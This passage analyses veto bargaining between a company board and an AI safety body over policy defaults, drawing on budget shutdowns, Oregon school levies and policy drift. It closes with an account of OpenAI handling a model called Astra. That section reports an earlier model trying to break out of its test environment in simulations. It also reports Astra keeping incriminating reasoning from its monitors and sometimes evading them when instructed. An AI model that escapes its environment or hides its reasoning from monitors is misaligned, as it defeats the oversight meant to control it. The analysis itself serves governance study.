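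Whether the proposer gains from being able to make offers indefinitely depends on what each side expects. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found two patterns among patient bargainers:

- **The proposer retreats.** The board opens with a demanding text and softens it after each refusal. A safety body that expects this will wait, so the board loses most of its advantage.
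- **The proposer "leapfrogs".** The board opens with a text so strict that only the strictest kind of safety body would accept it. If the safety body refuses, the board infers that it is more moderate and holds out for a looser text.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining (2020)* studies another way to deal with private information, in which the proposer offers a menu of options. In the example, the board could offer both 7 and 9. A safety body at 9 would choose 9. One at 8 is equally far from both and might accept 7. If the board thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the body is the stricter type, the menu produces an outcome 4.8 points from the board's ideal on average. Offering only 6 would reduce that distance slightly, to 4.6 points, but with a 40 percent chance of deadlock.

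The safety body may not know which policy it should want, because that depends on how dangerous the model is. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining (2023)* analyzes a case in which neither side knows what the veto player should want, and the proposer decides what information to produce. Managers who run a company's safety tests are in a similar position to the proposer. They could choose tests that make agreement more likely without making the policy better, so avoiding deadlock is not always a good sign.

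Sometimes the proposer wants a refusal. Cameron and McCarty describe "blame game" vetoes, in which Congress tries to make the President look extreme to voters by sending him a bill he will reject. A board might do the same to make a safety body look unreasonable to investors or staff. But they would have to be able to see the offer, and negotiations inside companies are mostly private.

People may also refuse an offer because they resent it. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In experiments, proposers tend to offer more than theory predicts, and recipients sometimes reject small offers that would have left them better off. The board's offer of 6 under a pause default is at least as provocative, since it leaves the safety body no better off than refusing would. But Cameron and McCarty warn that the ultimatum game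 differs from veto bargaining in important ways, and in 2004 they knew of little or no experimental work on veto games.

### Who can afford to wait

Primo's result that patience makes no difference assumes that one side makes all the offers and that delay does no harm beyond keeping the default policy in place. Either assumption may fail in a company. Suppose the default is 5 and the safety body drafts the rule. Large customers will not sign contracts until they know the final rules, and the board minds this as much as it would mind moving 1 point from its ideal. Refusing is then as bad for the board as a policy 3 points from its ideal, instead of 2, so it will accept a rule as strict as 6. If the board drafts the rule and delay hurts the safety body by the same amount instead, the safety body will accept a rule as loose as 4.

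Harm from delay can therefore break gridlock, but the side that cannot wait gets a worse deal. If both sides can make offers, the proposer's own impatience also matters, because the other side can refuse and wait for its turn to draft. Wikisum's *McCarty*, an unsigned summary of a 2000 article by Nolan McCarty, states that a veto is useful only to someone with the patience to use it.

The default largely determines which body is under more pressure to settle. During a pause, the company loses revenue each week and competitors may release similar models, so the pressure falls mainly on the board. If the company is allowed to sell the model during the dispute, the pressure falls mainly on the safety body, because the risk it objects to continues. The pressure can also change during the dispute, since a policy whose wording stays the same may permit more risk as models improve.

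### A default that nobody believes

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law fixes the default and that the proposer cannot change it. A company's default may be less certain, because executives might lift a pause after a few weeks, reinterpret it, or grant an exception to an important customer. The bargain depends on what the two bodies expect to happen after a refusal, even if that differs from the written default.

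Suppose the rules call for a pause, but both bodies think it has only an even chance of holding. If it fails, the company will sell the model with no rule. If the safety body refuses an offer, it will end up 2 points from its ideal if the pause holds and 8 points away if it fails, for an average of 5. If it judges offers by that average, it will accept any rule down to 3, so a board that drafts the rule gets what it wanted. The rule would have been 6 if both bodies had been sure the pause would hold, and 5 if the default had been a reliable 5.

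## Evidence from budgets that were not agreed

The bargaining model makes two predictions that researchers can test with public records. A harsh default should make both sides more willing to agree, and the agreement should favor the side that minds the default less. Budgets are the best evidence because the law usually specifies what happens without one, that default varies from place to place, and the results are sums of money, which are easy to compare.

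### Oregon's school budgets

In the 1970s, an Oregon school district could raise property tax up to a yearly limit without asking its voters, but needed their approval to raise more. In many districts, the limit was too low to fund the schools. A district that lost the vote might have to close its schools unless its limit was high enough to keep them running. The Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985) attributed the closures to these limits, which were in the state constitution, and to the schools' heavy dependence on property tax.

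Romer and Rosenthal used the differences between districts to test their model in several studies. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) examined 111 districts that voted on their budgets for 1971–72. The first proposals averaged $957 per student. The study allowed for household income, the tax cost to each household and the number of students per family, and estimated that a district could not keep its schools open with a fallback below about $211 per student. Districts with a fallback just below that level proposed to spend 14.3 percent more than districts just above it. Given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percent.

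The results support the model where the default would close the schools, but they are weaker evidence about milder differences. The researchers assumed that all defaults below the threshold were equally threatening. Above it, a more generous default went with slightly higher proposals, which the theory allows if officials cannot predict who will turn out to vote. The study is therefore better evidence about defaults that stop an organization from operating than about small steps along a scale like the running example's 0 to 10.

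Voters' beliefs about the fallback seem to have mattered more than its true level. State aid averaged $229 per student and would have continued after a refusal, but Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved as if it did not exist. If voters had taken the aid into account, nearly all the districts would have been above the closure threshold. The researchers inferred this from spending patterns and did not interview voters, but their finding suggests that a proposer can gain from the other side's ignorance about the default. A board that knows the company's finances could similarly make a pause sound more ruinous than it would be.

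Oregon law let districts try again when a budget failed. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first attempt, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. Schools in some districts closed for several months, but this was rare.

The districts reached agreement largely on the proposer's terms, with officials conceding little between votes. Of the 42 that held a second vote, 16 proposed the same amount again, 3 proposed slightly more, and only 10 cut their proposal by more than 2 percent. Most of the change came from the electorate. Turnout tended to be higher when a budget passed than at the first vote, and in some districts the number of "no" votes fell even as turnout rose, which may mean that people changed their minds as closure approached. Ladha and colleagues also cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one after more women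 with school-age children came to vote.

Later work found a similar pattern in some places but not others. Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986 in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, and concluded that large districts used low fallbacks and implicit threats of closure to get more money than voters wanted to spend. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) studied 544 districts in New York State in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*. Large districts there also seemed to seek the biggest budget they could get, but small ones proposed roughly what the typical voter wanted. A proposer can exploit a harsh default only if it wants something the other side doesn't.

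### When Oregon softened its default

Districts with low fallbacks may also have differed from the others in other ways. Oregon's "safety net" provided a better test in 1987 by raising the fallback to at least the previous year's spending, so the same officials now faced voters who had much less to fear from rejecting a budget. Corcoran and colleagues found that the change made officials much less able to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

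Oregon's voters had rejected an earlier version of this protection by 252,061 to 112,570. The legislature's 1977 proposal would have let a district levy the previous year's amount plus 6 percent after two failed votes, as long as this did not exceed the amount voters had just rejected. The Oregon Legislative Revenue Office attributed the repeated defeat of school finance measures partly to fears of higher taxes and less local control. The softer default would have protected voters from threats of closure, but it would also have let officials spend money that voters had refused them.

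In 1979, Oregon tried splitting the question instead. One ballot asked for the basic levy with an allowance for growth, and a second asked for anything more, so voters could refuse the extras without closing the schools. Levies then rose by 17.5 percent in 1980 and 20.5 percent in 1981. These increases don't necessarily mean the split failed to restrain spending, because the state had also begun to subsidize homeowners' taxes on the basic levy, which made it cheaper to vote for. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had to ask voters for a levy every year.

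A board and a safety body could split their proposals in the same way. If they agree on tests for a new model but not on who may use it, they could vote on the tests separately, so that neither could block the tests to get its way on access.

### States with and without shutdowns

The Oregon studies mainly show who benefits from a harsh default. Statewide budgets are better evidence of whether such a default makes legislators agree on time, because only some states must shut down their governments when a budget is late.

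Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) treated late state budgets as cases of gridlock. They argued that lateness hurts lawmakers politically and personally, that the amount of harm depends on a state's institutions, and that lawmakers compromise more readily when the harm is greater. Their data confirmed this. A state budget researcher interviewed in Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns* reported that, in states with shutdown rules, budgets were no more likely to be late when different parties shared power than when one party controlled the government.

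This is striking because divided government is otherwise one of the main causes of late budgets. Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen (2012), in *Late budgets*, collected the completion dates of state budgets from 1988 to 2007 and found 23 percent of them late, mainly because of divided government and changes in the economy. They interpreted the delays as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Good Authority's *Lessons from state governments about the government shutdown*, which summarizes the same data, notes that many of these budgets were seriously late.

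A shutdown rule therefore seems to offset much of the effect of political division, though this is not an estimate of how many late budgets the rule prevents. States also chose their own rules, so those that risk a shutdown may differ from the others in ways that make agreement easier.

Lawmakers probably respond to a shutdown because voters can punish them for it. *Irresponsible Parties, Responsible Voters?* used twenty years of state data and found that incumbents lost their seats more often after budget gridlock, and that voters blamed members of the majority party. In NewtownPANow's *Why election years mean faster state budgets* (2026), experts said that candidates seeking re-election want to avoid long negotiations that opponents could use against them. The members of a safety body don't face voters, and some may not lose pay or reputation if a model sits idle, so a deadlock may instead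 harm people who have no vote in the matter.

In Pennsylvania, a late budget used to mean a shutdown, until the state's Supreme Court removed that threat in 2009. The state has since had its longest impasse, which lasted 270 days, according to News From The States. In 2025, when another budget was nearly three months overdue, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that school districts were borrowing to stay open and counties had sent staff home without pay. The milder default had moved much of the harm from the negotiators to local governments, which could not end the dispute. Polarization has also grown since 2009, so the court's decision may explain only part of these delays.

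Lawmakers can also avoid a harsh default without resolving their disagreement. Michigan's government would have to close without a budget, but the state had at least twice passed short "continuation budgets" at the previous year's spending level when the deadline came close (WCMU, 2025). These cases would count as successes in a tally of missed deadlines, even though the two sides still disagreed about the year's budget.

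### Cyprus without a tax law

Cyprus became independent in 1960 with a constitution that divided power between its Greek Cypriot majority and its Turkish Cypriot minority. A law imposing taxes needed separate majorities of the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of the House of Representatives, so either group could veto it. The existing tax law had an end date, so the default was that it would lapse.

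The Cyprus House of Representatives' *Historical review* recounts that in 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members voted against extending the tax law and later against a new income tax bill. They wanted the government to carry out other parts of the constitution first, including their community's guaranteed share of civil service jobs. The Prussian government had outlasted its parliament because the old taxes continued. In Cyprus they did not, so the treasury immediately lost revenue, while taxpayers may have gained for a time.

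The two sides still didn't compromise on a common tax. Antifon's *Point 5 of November 30 1963 proposal* (2011) reproduces a passage describing what they did instead, from the proposals that President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, made in November 1963. After several months with no tax legislation, the House passed an income tax for people who were not citizens. The Greek and Turkish Communal Chambers then each passed a tax on their own community, so the country had three income tax laws. The House's history omits these laws and describes Cyprus as going without the relevant legislation for four years. Both accounts come from the Greek Cypriot side.

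Makarios proposed abolishing the separate majorities, and Turkish Cypriot leaders refused. Fighting between the communities broke out in December 1963, for reasons that went well beyond taxes. The Turkish Cypriot members stopped attending the House, which ended their veto, and the House went on to legislate without them.

The lapse hurt the shared government, but each community could still raise money by itself, which limited the pressure to agree. A company's rules could split in a similar way after they expired. Research staff might follow the safety body's draft while sales staff followed the board's, and each group could reasonably say that no common policy forbade it.

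### The spending cuts of 2013

In August 2011, the US Congress designed a default to be too unpleasant to use. It gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until late November to agree on ways to reduce deficits by at least $1.2 trillion over ten years. If Congress did not pass such a plan, automatic cuts known as sequestration would begin in January 2013. Half would fall on defense, which many Republicans wanted to protect, and half on other programs, including many that Democrats valued.

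The committee failed. Congress delayed the cuts by two months but did not replace them, and they took effect on March 1, 2013, removing about $85 billion from that year's budget. Agencies put hundreds of thousands of employees on unpaid leave, and Head Start, a program for young children from poor families, cut places. Social Security pensions and Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, were exempt.

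When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights in April 2013, the delays attracted a lot of attention, and Congress passed a law within days that let the aviation agency move money to keep controllers at work. The other cuts stayed in place. That December, after a 16-day shutdown over other issues, the parties agreed to replace part of the cuts for the next two years. Later agreements eased the limits again.

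The default failed to force a deal partly because the two sides did not dislike it equally, or strongly enough. Many Republicans preferred smaller defense budgets to higher taxes, and the cuts gave those who mainly wanted lower spending some of what they wanted. The cuts were also more than a year away when the committee gave up, so there was still time to hope that an election would change the bargain.

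Volcker Alliance's *Fuss Budgeting* still suggests a fallback of tax increases and spending cuts "sufficiently obnoxious to both parties" to make them negotiate seriously. It also suggests a personal penalty, with members of Congress losing their pay or access to campaign funds for each day without a budget. The second proposal avoids a weakness of the 2013 cuts, since the penalty would fall on the people who can agree on a budget. But a personal penalty could work badly for a safety body. If its members lost money whenever they refused a proposal, the board could pressure them into accepting a dangerous one.

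### The shutdown of 2025

On October 1, 2025, most of the annual funding for the US government lapsed. Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but they needed Democratic votes to reach the 60 required to advance a funding bill in the Senate. Democrats refused to provide those votes unless Republicans extended health insurance subsidies that were due to expire at the end of the year. The resulting shutdown lasted 43 days, eight days longer than the previous record.

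Under the default, agencies stopped work not covered by an exception, and employees who protected life and property had to keep working without pay until the dispute ended. About 1.4 million federal workers were sent home or worked unpaid. November food aid for millions of people on low incomes was delayed or reduced, and the government ordered airlines to cut flights because of a shortage of air traffic controllers. Members of Congress were still paid, as they are in every shutdown, but their staff were not.

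The shutdown ended on November 12, after eight senators who caucus with the Democrats voted with nearly all the Republicans. The agreement funded some departments for the full year and the rest until January 30, 2026. It also included back pay for workers and a promise to Democrats of a Senate vote on the subsidies. The vote failed in December, and the subsidies expired.

Democrats had refused in order to change a policy, but they gave way without changing it. The default probably hurt them more than they expected, because it harmed public services and employees they wanted to protect. The subsidies would also expire by default, so Republicans could end them by doing nothing. A safety body could face a similar problem if it blocked a release to obtain better security. The block might cost the company money, but the existing security would stay in place during the deadlock, which would suit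 a board that was content with it.

The agreement did not end the underlying disputes either. Funding for much of the government lapsed again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security lost its funding again on February 14 in a dispute over immigration enforcement. A harsh default can produce a temporary agreement and then take effect again a few weeks later.

Some legal scholars would replace such defaults. In *Preventing Government Shutdowns*, Louk and Gamage (2015) describe modern budget negotiations as games of chicken, in which each side stays on a collision course hoping the other will turn away. They argue for default budgets that would prevent shutdowns.

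### Budgets that roll over

An automatic default budget would keep services running, but it could also weaken the legislature. Good Authority's *Government shutdowns are the worst kind of budgetary reversion* explains that English parliamentarians gained leverage over the Crown because its authority to spend lapsed every year. The Crown had to return to Parliament for a new budget, and Parliament could ask for something in exchange. If the old budget continued automatically, a ruler who was satisfied with it would have no reason to return.

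Argentina shows how much this can help an executive. Its law extends the previous year's budget if Congress does not pass a new one. Javier Milei, who had promised to cut public spending, became president in December 2023 with few supporters in Congress. Congress passed no budget for 2024 or 2025, so the 2023 budget remained the basis for spending in both years.

Prices more than doubled during 2024, so a budget fixed in pesos bought much less unless somebody raised it. The government could do that by decree, which let it decide which programs would keep up with inflation. Milei's opponents could not protect a program by refusing to pass his budget, because refusal left him with lower real spending and wide discretion over it. Public universities were among the institutions whose funding fell behind, and they led large protests in April 2024. Argentina did not get a new budget until December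 2025, after Milei's party had gained seats in the October elections.

Rollover had the opposite effect on Oregon's school officials, who lost power when the previous budget became the default. They wanted to spend more than the year before, but voters could reject the increase and still keep the previous budget. Milei wanted to spend less, and inflation cut the real value of the old budget without a vote. Whether a rollover restrains an executive therefore depends on what the executive wants and on whether the old amounts keep their real value.

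### How far the comparison extends

Budgets have deadlines every year, and both sides usually want some budget to exist. A party that gives way one year can try again the next, which makes compromise easier. An amendment to a safety policy may have no deadline, and the accepted text could remain in force for years, so either body might hold out longer than a legislature would. Oregon's voters also differ from a small safety body, whose members can negotiate with the board and coordinate their refusals.

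Shutdowns are only partial, because soldiers, air traffic controllers and many other essential workers keep working. The record does not show how quickly legislators would settle if all of that work stopped, or that a complete pause on an AI company's work would produce an agreement sooner. Managers might be unwilling to enforce such a pause if it stopped them from fixing security flaws in models that customers already used.

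The greatest difference is what an agreement can repair. After a shutdown, Congress can restore funding and give workers back pay. The 35-day shutdown of 2018–19 reduced US economic output by $11 billion, but all except $3 billion was later recovered, according to Congressional Budget Office figures in *States Brace for Another Potential Shutdown* (Theal and Farmer, 2023). Some harm is still permanent, because back pay does not undo an eviction or a missed medical appointment.

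A pause on releasing a model resembles a funding lapse in this respect, because the company can usually release the model later, though it may lose customers in the meantime. Under a default that permits release, the company can switch off its own service if the bodies later agree that the model was too dangerous, but it cannot undo an attack that a customer has already carried out with it. It also cannot recall copies of the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, if it has published them or thieves have stolen them.

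## Keeping the old policy

The simplest default is to keep the existing safety policy in force until the board and the safety body agree to change it. Employees already know the policy, and customers and outside testers have made plans around it. Both bodies have also accepted it at some point, which is not true of either body's new proposal.

The main advantage of keeping the old policy is that neither body can weaken it alone. If the board wants to drop a test that delays a profitable release, it needs the safety body's consent, and it gains nothing by stalling because the test continues in the meantime. The safety body also cannot tighten the policy alone. The default therefore protects whatever the old policy contains, which is valuable if its tests are demanding but does not address dangers it has no test for.

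### New York's expired contracts

New York has used this default for public employees' labor contracts since 1982. Under the Triborough Amendment, a public employer must continue all the terms of an expired contract until it negotiates a new one, so it cannot cut pay or benefits by waiting for the contract to run out. The amendment is part of the state's Taylor Law, which also forbids public employees to strike, with a penalty of two days' pay for each day on strike.

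Many of these contracts include a pay schedule with automatic raises, or "steps", for each year of service. The steps continue after the contract expires, so an employer's wage bill can grow without any new agreement. Critics of the amendment say this leaves unions little reason to accept concessions when tax revenue falls. Unions reply that the amendment only balances the ban on strikes.

New York City's teachers worked under an expired contract for more than four years. It ran out in October 2009, when the financial crisis had weakened the city's finances, and they got a new one in 2014, after Mayor Michael Bloomberg had left office. Until then they kept their benefits and scheduled raises for seniority but received no general raise. The new contract raised pay by 18 percent over nine years, starting in 2009. Both sides found the default of keeping the old contract tolerable enough to wait,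 and the union could expect better terms from the new mayor, with whom it settled.

The amendment favors whichever side prefers the old terms to a likely compromise, and which side that is depends on the economy. It protects employees from cuts in a recession and helps the employer when prices rise quickly, as inflation helped Milei under Argentina's old budget.

The amendment also has an exception that a safety policy could copy. If a union strikes during the negotiations, the employer no longer has to continue the old terms. Similarly, a board that released a model without the required approval could face a stricter rule than the old policy until the two bodies agreed.

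### Policy drift

Political scientists call it policy drift when a rule's effects change because the world has changed and the rule's text has not. The United States federal minimum wage, for example, has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009, and by 2025 inflation had removed about a third of its purchasing power. Opponents of a higher minimum wage could cut its real value by blocking increases, without Congress voting for a cut.

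The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used drift to explain how American families came to face greater risks even though opponents of social programs had mostly failed to repeal them. Research that looked only at changes in the law found a fairly stable welfare state. But jobs became less secure, employers cut back health and pension benefits, and the programs did not expand to cover the added risks. Hacker argued that this was partly deliberate, because opponents could see the gap growing and used their vetoes to block attempts to close it.

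A veto that keeps the old safety policy in place can stop the board from weakening it, but the old policy may provide less protection as models become more capable. Suppose the policy gives staff one day to review a customer's suspicious requests. That may be enough if an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but the same rule provides much less protection if a stronger model can complete the attack in an hour.

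The bargaining model's strictness example shows how the two bodies can fail to repair the damage. On a scale of 0 to 10, the board's ideal is 3 and the safety body's is 8. Suppose the old policy started at 5 and a stronger model lowers its effective strictness to 4. The safety body wants to restore the lost protection, but the policy is now only 1 point from the board's ideal, and the board refuses anything stricter. Since 4 lies within the gridlock interval, the policy stays there.

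If later models lower the effective strictness to 1, even the board finds the rules too loose. The board will then accept any strictness from 1 to 5, and the safety body will accept anything stricter than 1, so the two can agree on a new policy.

| Effective strictness of the old policy | Agreed rule if the board proposes | Agreed rule if the safety body proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (no change) | 5 (no change) |
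| 4 | 4 (no change) | 4 (no change) |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |

If the board proposes, the new rule is 3, so the policy never regains its original strictness. The board has gained 2 points from drift without proposing to loosen the policy. If the safety body proposes, the new rule is 5, which restores the original protection.

A safety body with the right to draft would get a better rule after severe drift than after mild drift. It still has little reason to hope for severe drift, because the company would operate at a strictness of 1 until the bodies noticed the problem and agreed on new text, and an attacker could do permanent harm during that time.

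Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel (2014) built a general model of this process in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*. In their model, a law's effect depends on both its text and outside events. Small shifts leave the outcome within the gridlock interval, so legislators do nothing, while a large enough shift forces them to act. They found that legislators may want to let an agency adjust the policy, even if it knows no more than they do and has somewhat different preferences, because it can respond to shifts that they couldn't correct themselves.

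A board and a safety body could agree in advance that a named official may shorten the one-day review period as models improve. They would have to trust the official's judgment and would probably want to limit how much the official could shorten the period. But they would not need a new agreement for each model.

Drift can also make a policy stricter. A rule that requires a month of outside testing before each release is a small burden for a company that releases one model a year, but a much larger one if it starts releasing monthly. If drift raised the policy from 5 to 9, the safety body would also prefer a somewhat looser rule, and the two bodies would agree on 7 or 8, depending on which body proposed.

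### The joint-decision trap

A policy can survive even if most of the people who control it think it works badly. Fritz Scharpf's *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) describes this problem in West Germany and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. West Germany's federal and state governments jointly planned and paid for programs such as university construction and regional development, while the Community's national governments jointly set farm policy. Both systems made it easier to continue expensive programs than to reform them.

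The trap requires that the central decision depend on the consent of the member governments and that this consent be unanimous or nearly so. Scharpf added that the effect of a failure to agree depends on whether a common policy already exists. Without one, each government is free to act alone. Once governments have a common policy that they cannot easily leave, a failure to agree keeps it in force, and the same unanimity rule protects the governments that benefit from the existing policy.

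European farm policy was Scharpf's leading example. The Community guaranteed farmers high prices for many products, so farmers produced large surpluses that the Community had to buy, store or sell abroad at a loss. Governments whose farmers benefited could veto reforms, which kept the guarantees in place. The voting rules were just as hard to change, because the governments that gained from their vetoes would have had to agree to give them up.

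A safety policy that needs joint consent meets the same conditions. If the consent requirement is part of the policy, neither body can remove it alone, even after both have seen that it works badly. Scharpf thought participants could escape by treating the decision as a shared problem instead of bargaining over their separate gains, though he considered this attitude hard to maintain. A board and a safety body at one company may find it easier to maintain than national governments do, because the same accident would hurt both.

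Outside pressure can also break a deadlock. In 1992, the European Community substantially cut its guaranteed farm prices after years of rising costs and during trade negotiations in which other countries demanded reform. This suggests that requiring joint decisions delays change more than it prevents it. If a change to an AI safety policy were delayed by several years, many generations of models could be released in the meantime.

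### When the policy does not mention the new model

Drift changes the effect of rules that already apply. In the running example, however, the old policy has no rules for the new model. The two presumptions that Ostrom contrasted would lead employees to opposite readings of it, and a third reading falls between them:

- The policy permits the model, because it contains no rule against it.
- The policy applies by analogy, so the company uses the requirements for the most capable models that the policy does cover, perhaps in a stronger form.
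- The policy forbids the model, because it authorizes only the kinds of model it describes.

Lawyers use all these approaches in different fields. Criminal law generally leaves people free to do what no statute prohibits, since it would be unfair to punish them without warning. In civil cases, judges often extend a rule to a similar situation that its drafters overlooked. American drug law bars companies from selling a new medicine until the regulator approves it, partly because patients cannot judge the danger themselves.

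Selling a powerful new model is more like selling a new medicine than like a citizen's ordinary conduct, because the developer does not yet know everything the product can do and outsiders would suffer much of the harm. But a ban on everything the policy does not mention could also stop staff from testing the model or using it to fix security flaws. A drafter who chose such a ban would need to list what employees may still do.

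Extending an existing rule by analogy avoids both extremes, but somebody has to decide which rule is similar enough and how much to strengthen it. The resulting default can also last longer than the alternatives. A default of 0 or 10 gives both bodies something to gain from new rules, but if the old tests put the new model at a strictness of 5, the default falls within the gridlock interval and either body can block a change. The company could therefore run its most capable model for years on tests that its staff designed for a weaker one.

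### The gap in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 had a gap of this kind. It defined two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and tracked them in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a general goal.

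OpenAI described possible safeguards for High models at length, including limits on internet access and continuous monitoring, but left the details for Critical models to a later version. It had no Critical models at the time and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

OpenAI also adopted an interim rule that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is an explicit version of the forbidding approach, and few company policies are as clear. An outsider who read only that line would expect work on a Critical model to stop until a new version of the framework appeared.

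Other parts of the document made the halt easier to end. OpenAI did not promise to specify the safeguards in a new version of the framework or to publish them before resuming work. Its general standard for Critical models was that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that this standard would suit any level of danger, so it told readers very little. The critique also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

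OpenAI's executives had the power to interpret these passages. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. But OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members and can act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The leadership also has the final say on amendments to the framework. Its decisions stand unless the board reverses them.

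For this reason, the events of 2026 are evidence about how a company reads an incomplete policy, and they tell us little about deadlock.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It began introducing stricter controls, including isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. It suspended only the internal activities that did not yet meet those controls.

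Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework needed to change, and called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". By then some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other tasks were still on hold. OpenAI also required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

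The press described the plan as a rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra without waiting for the rewrite. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. It released the model two days later, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

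OpenAI argued that it had met the framework's standard. It said a company with a model like Astra has to protect against malicious users and against harmful actions by the model itself, and it described safeguards against both. In tests where users tried to trick the model into helping with prohibited cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In a simulation OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

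OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors check. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient anyway, because Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. Because OpenAI had not written a Critical standard in advance, nobody outside the company could tell whether this weakening of the monitoring should have delayed the release.

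This is Not For Private Gain's main criticism. Its September 2026 report accuses OpenAI of improvising the protections "at the moment of need". The campaign credits OpenAI with recognizing the problem and slowing its training, but argues that a framework should prepare a company for a dangerous capability, and that an update in response to a serious incident comes too late. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, described Astra as the first model to trigger tougher safeguards that OpenAI's protocol mandated. The protocol did mandate the general standard, but OpenAI chose the particular safeguards in the weeks before the release.

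Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends partly on the word "reached". OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt never applied, because Astra did not officially reach the Critical level until September 1, when the new safeguards were already in place. But OpenAI has treated other models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. If it had done the same with Astra on August 7, the duty to halt would have applied to all further development of the model.

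The other word is "specified", which the text leaves open to two interpretations. If a list of controls in a company announcement counts as a specification, OpenAI could end the halt almost as soon as it began. If only a new version of the framework counts, OpenAI continued to develop Astra and then released it while the rule still required a halt. The second interpretation fits better with OpenAI's statement that it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, although an expectation is weaker than a promise.

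OpenAI seems to have worked by analogy. Most of its new measures, such as isolation, restricted access and monitoring, were stronger forms of the ones it had already described for High models. This may have been sensible engineering, and a complete halt could have delayed work on the safeguards. But it means that even a written ban on further work may not stop that work if the company's leadership decides what the policy means. Legal enforcement would probably not have changed this, because OpenAI had designated a different document as its framework under California law.

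OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* by mid-November 2026. On September 1, its announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 update. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed nine items between October 7 and November 9, including a revision of the document that sets out how its models should behave, but no new framework. A new version could have appeared elsewhere unnoticed, though this is unlikely after such a public announcement.

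OpenAI has meanwhile added requirements outside the framework. In November, it described safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and a practice of training its frontier models without live internet access. Hacker uses the term "layering" for when policymakers add new rules beside old ones without replacing them. Layering let OpenAI respond faster than a full rewrite would have, but it makes the rules harder to identify, since an employee or a regulator now has to read several announcements alongside the April 2025 framework.

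### When today's agreement becomes tomorrow's default

If the old policy always continues after a deadlock, any new agreement becomes the old policy in the next dispute. Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper (2016) studied the effect of this in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. In their model, two parties repeatedly choose between two policies, and events change how much each party likes them. The latest agreement stays in force until both parties consent to a change.

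They found that the parties bargain harder than their current disagreement justifies. Each worries that it will want to reverse a concession later and that the other will refuse. Even parties with very similar preferences can behave as if they were strongly opposed. If they are patient enough, they may never change the policy.

A two-year example shows why. Suppose a strict rule is in force and the bodies are considering a loose one. Each year the evidence about the model is either reassuring or troubling. The numbers below are what each body would gain in a year from having the loose rule instead of the strict one.

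| | Reassuring evidence | Troubling evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 3 | 1 |
| Safety body | 1 | −5 |

This year's evidence is reassuring, so both bodies would be better off with the loose rule for now. Next year's evidence is equally likely to be reassuring or troubling. If they loosen the rule and next year's evidence is troubling, the safety body will want the strict rule back, but the board will refuse because it still gains 1 from the loose one.

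If the safety body agrees to loosen the policy now, it gains 1 this year and has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 5 next year, for an average total of −1. If it refuses, it gains nothing this year, but next year it can agree to loosen if the evidence is reassuring and refuse otherwise, which is worth 0.5 on average. It therefore refuses a change that both bodies currently want. A board under a loose rule has a similar reason to refuse a temporary tightening, since the safety body may never agree to loosen the rule again.

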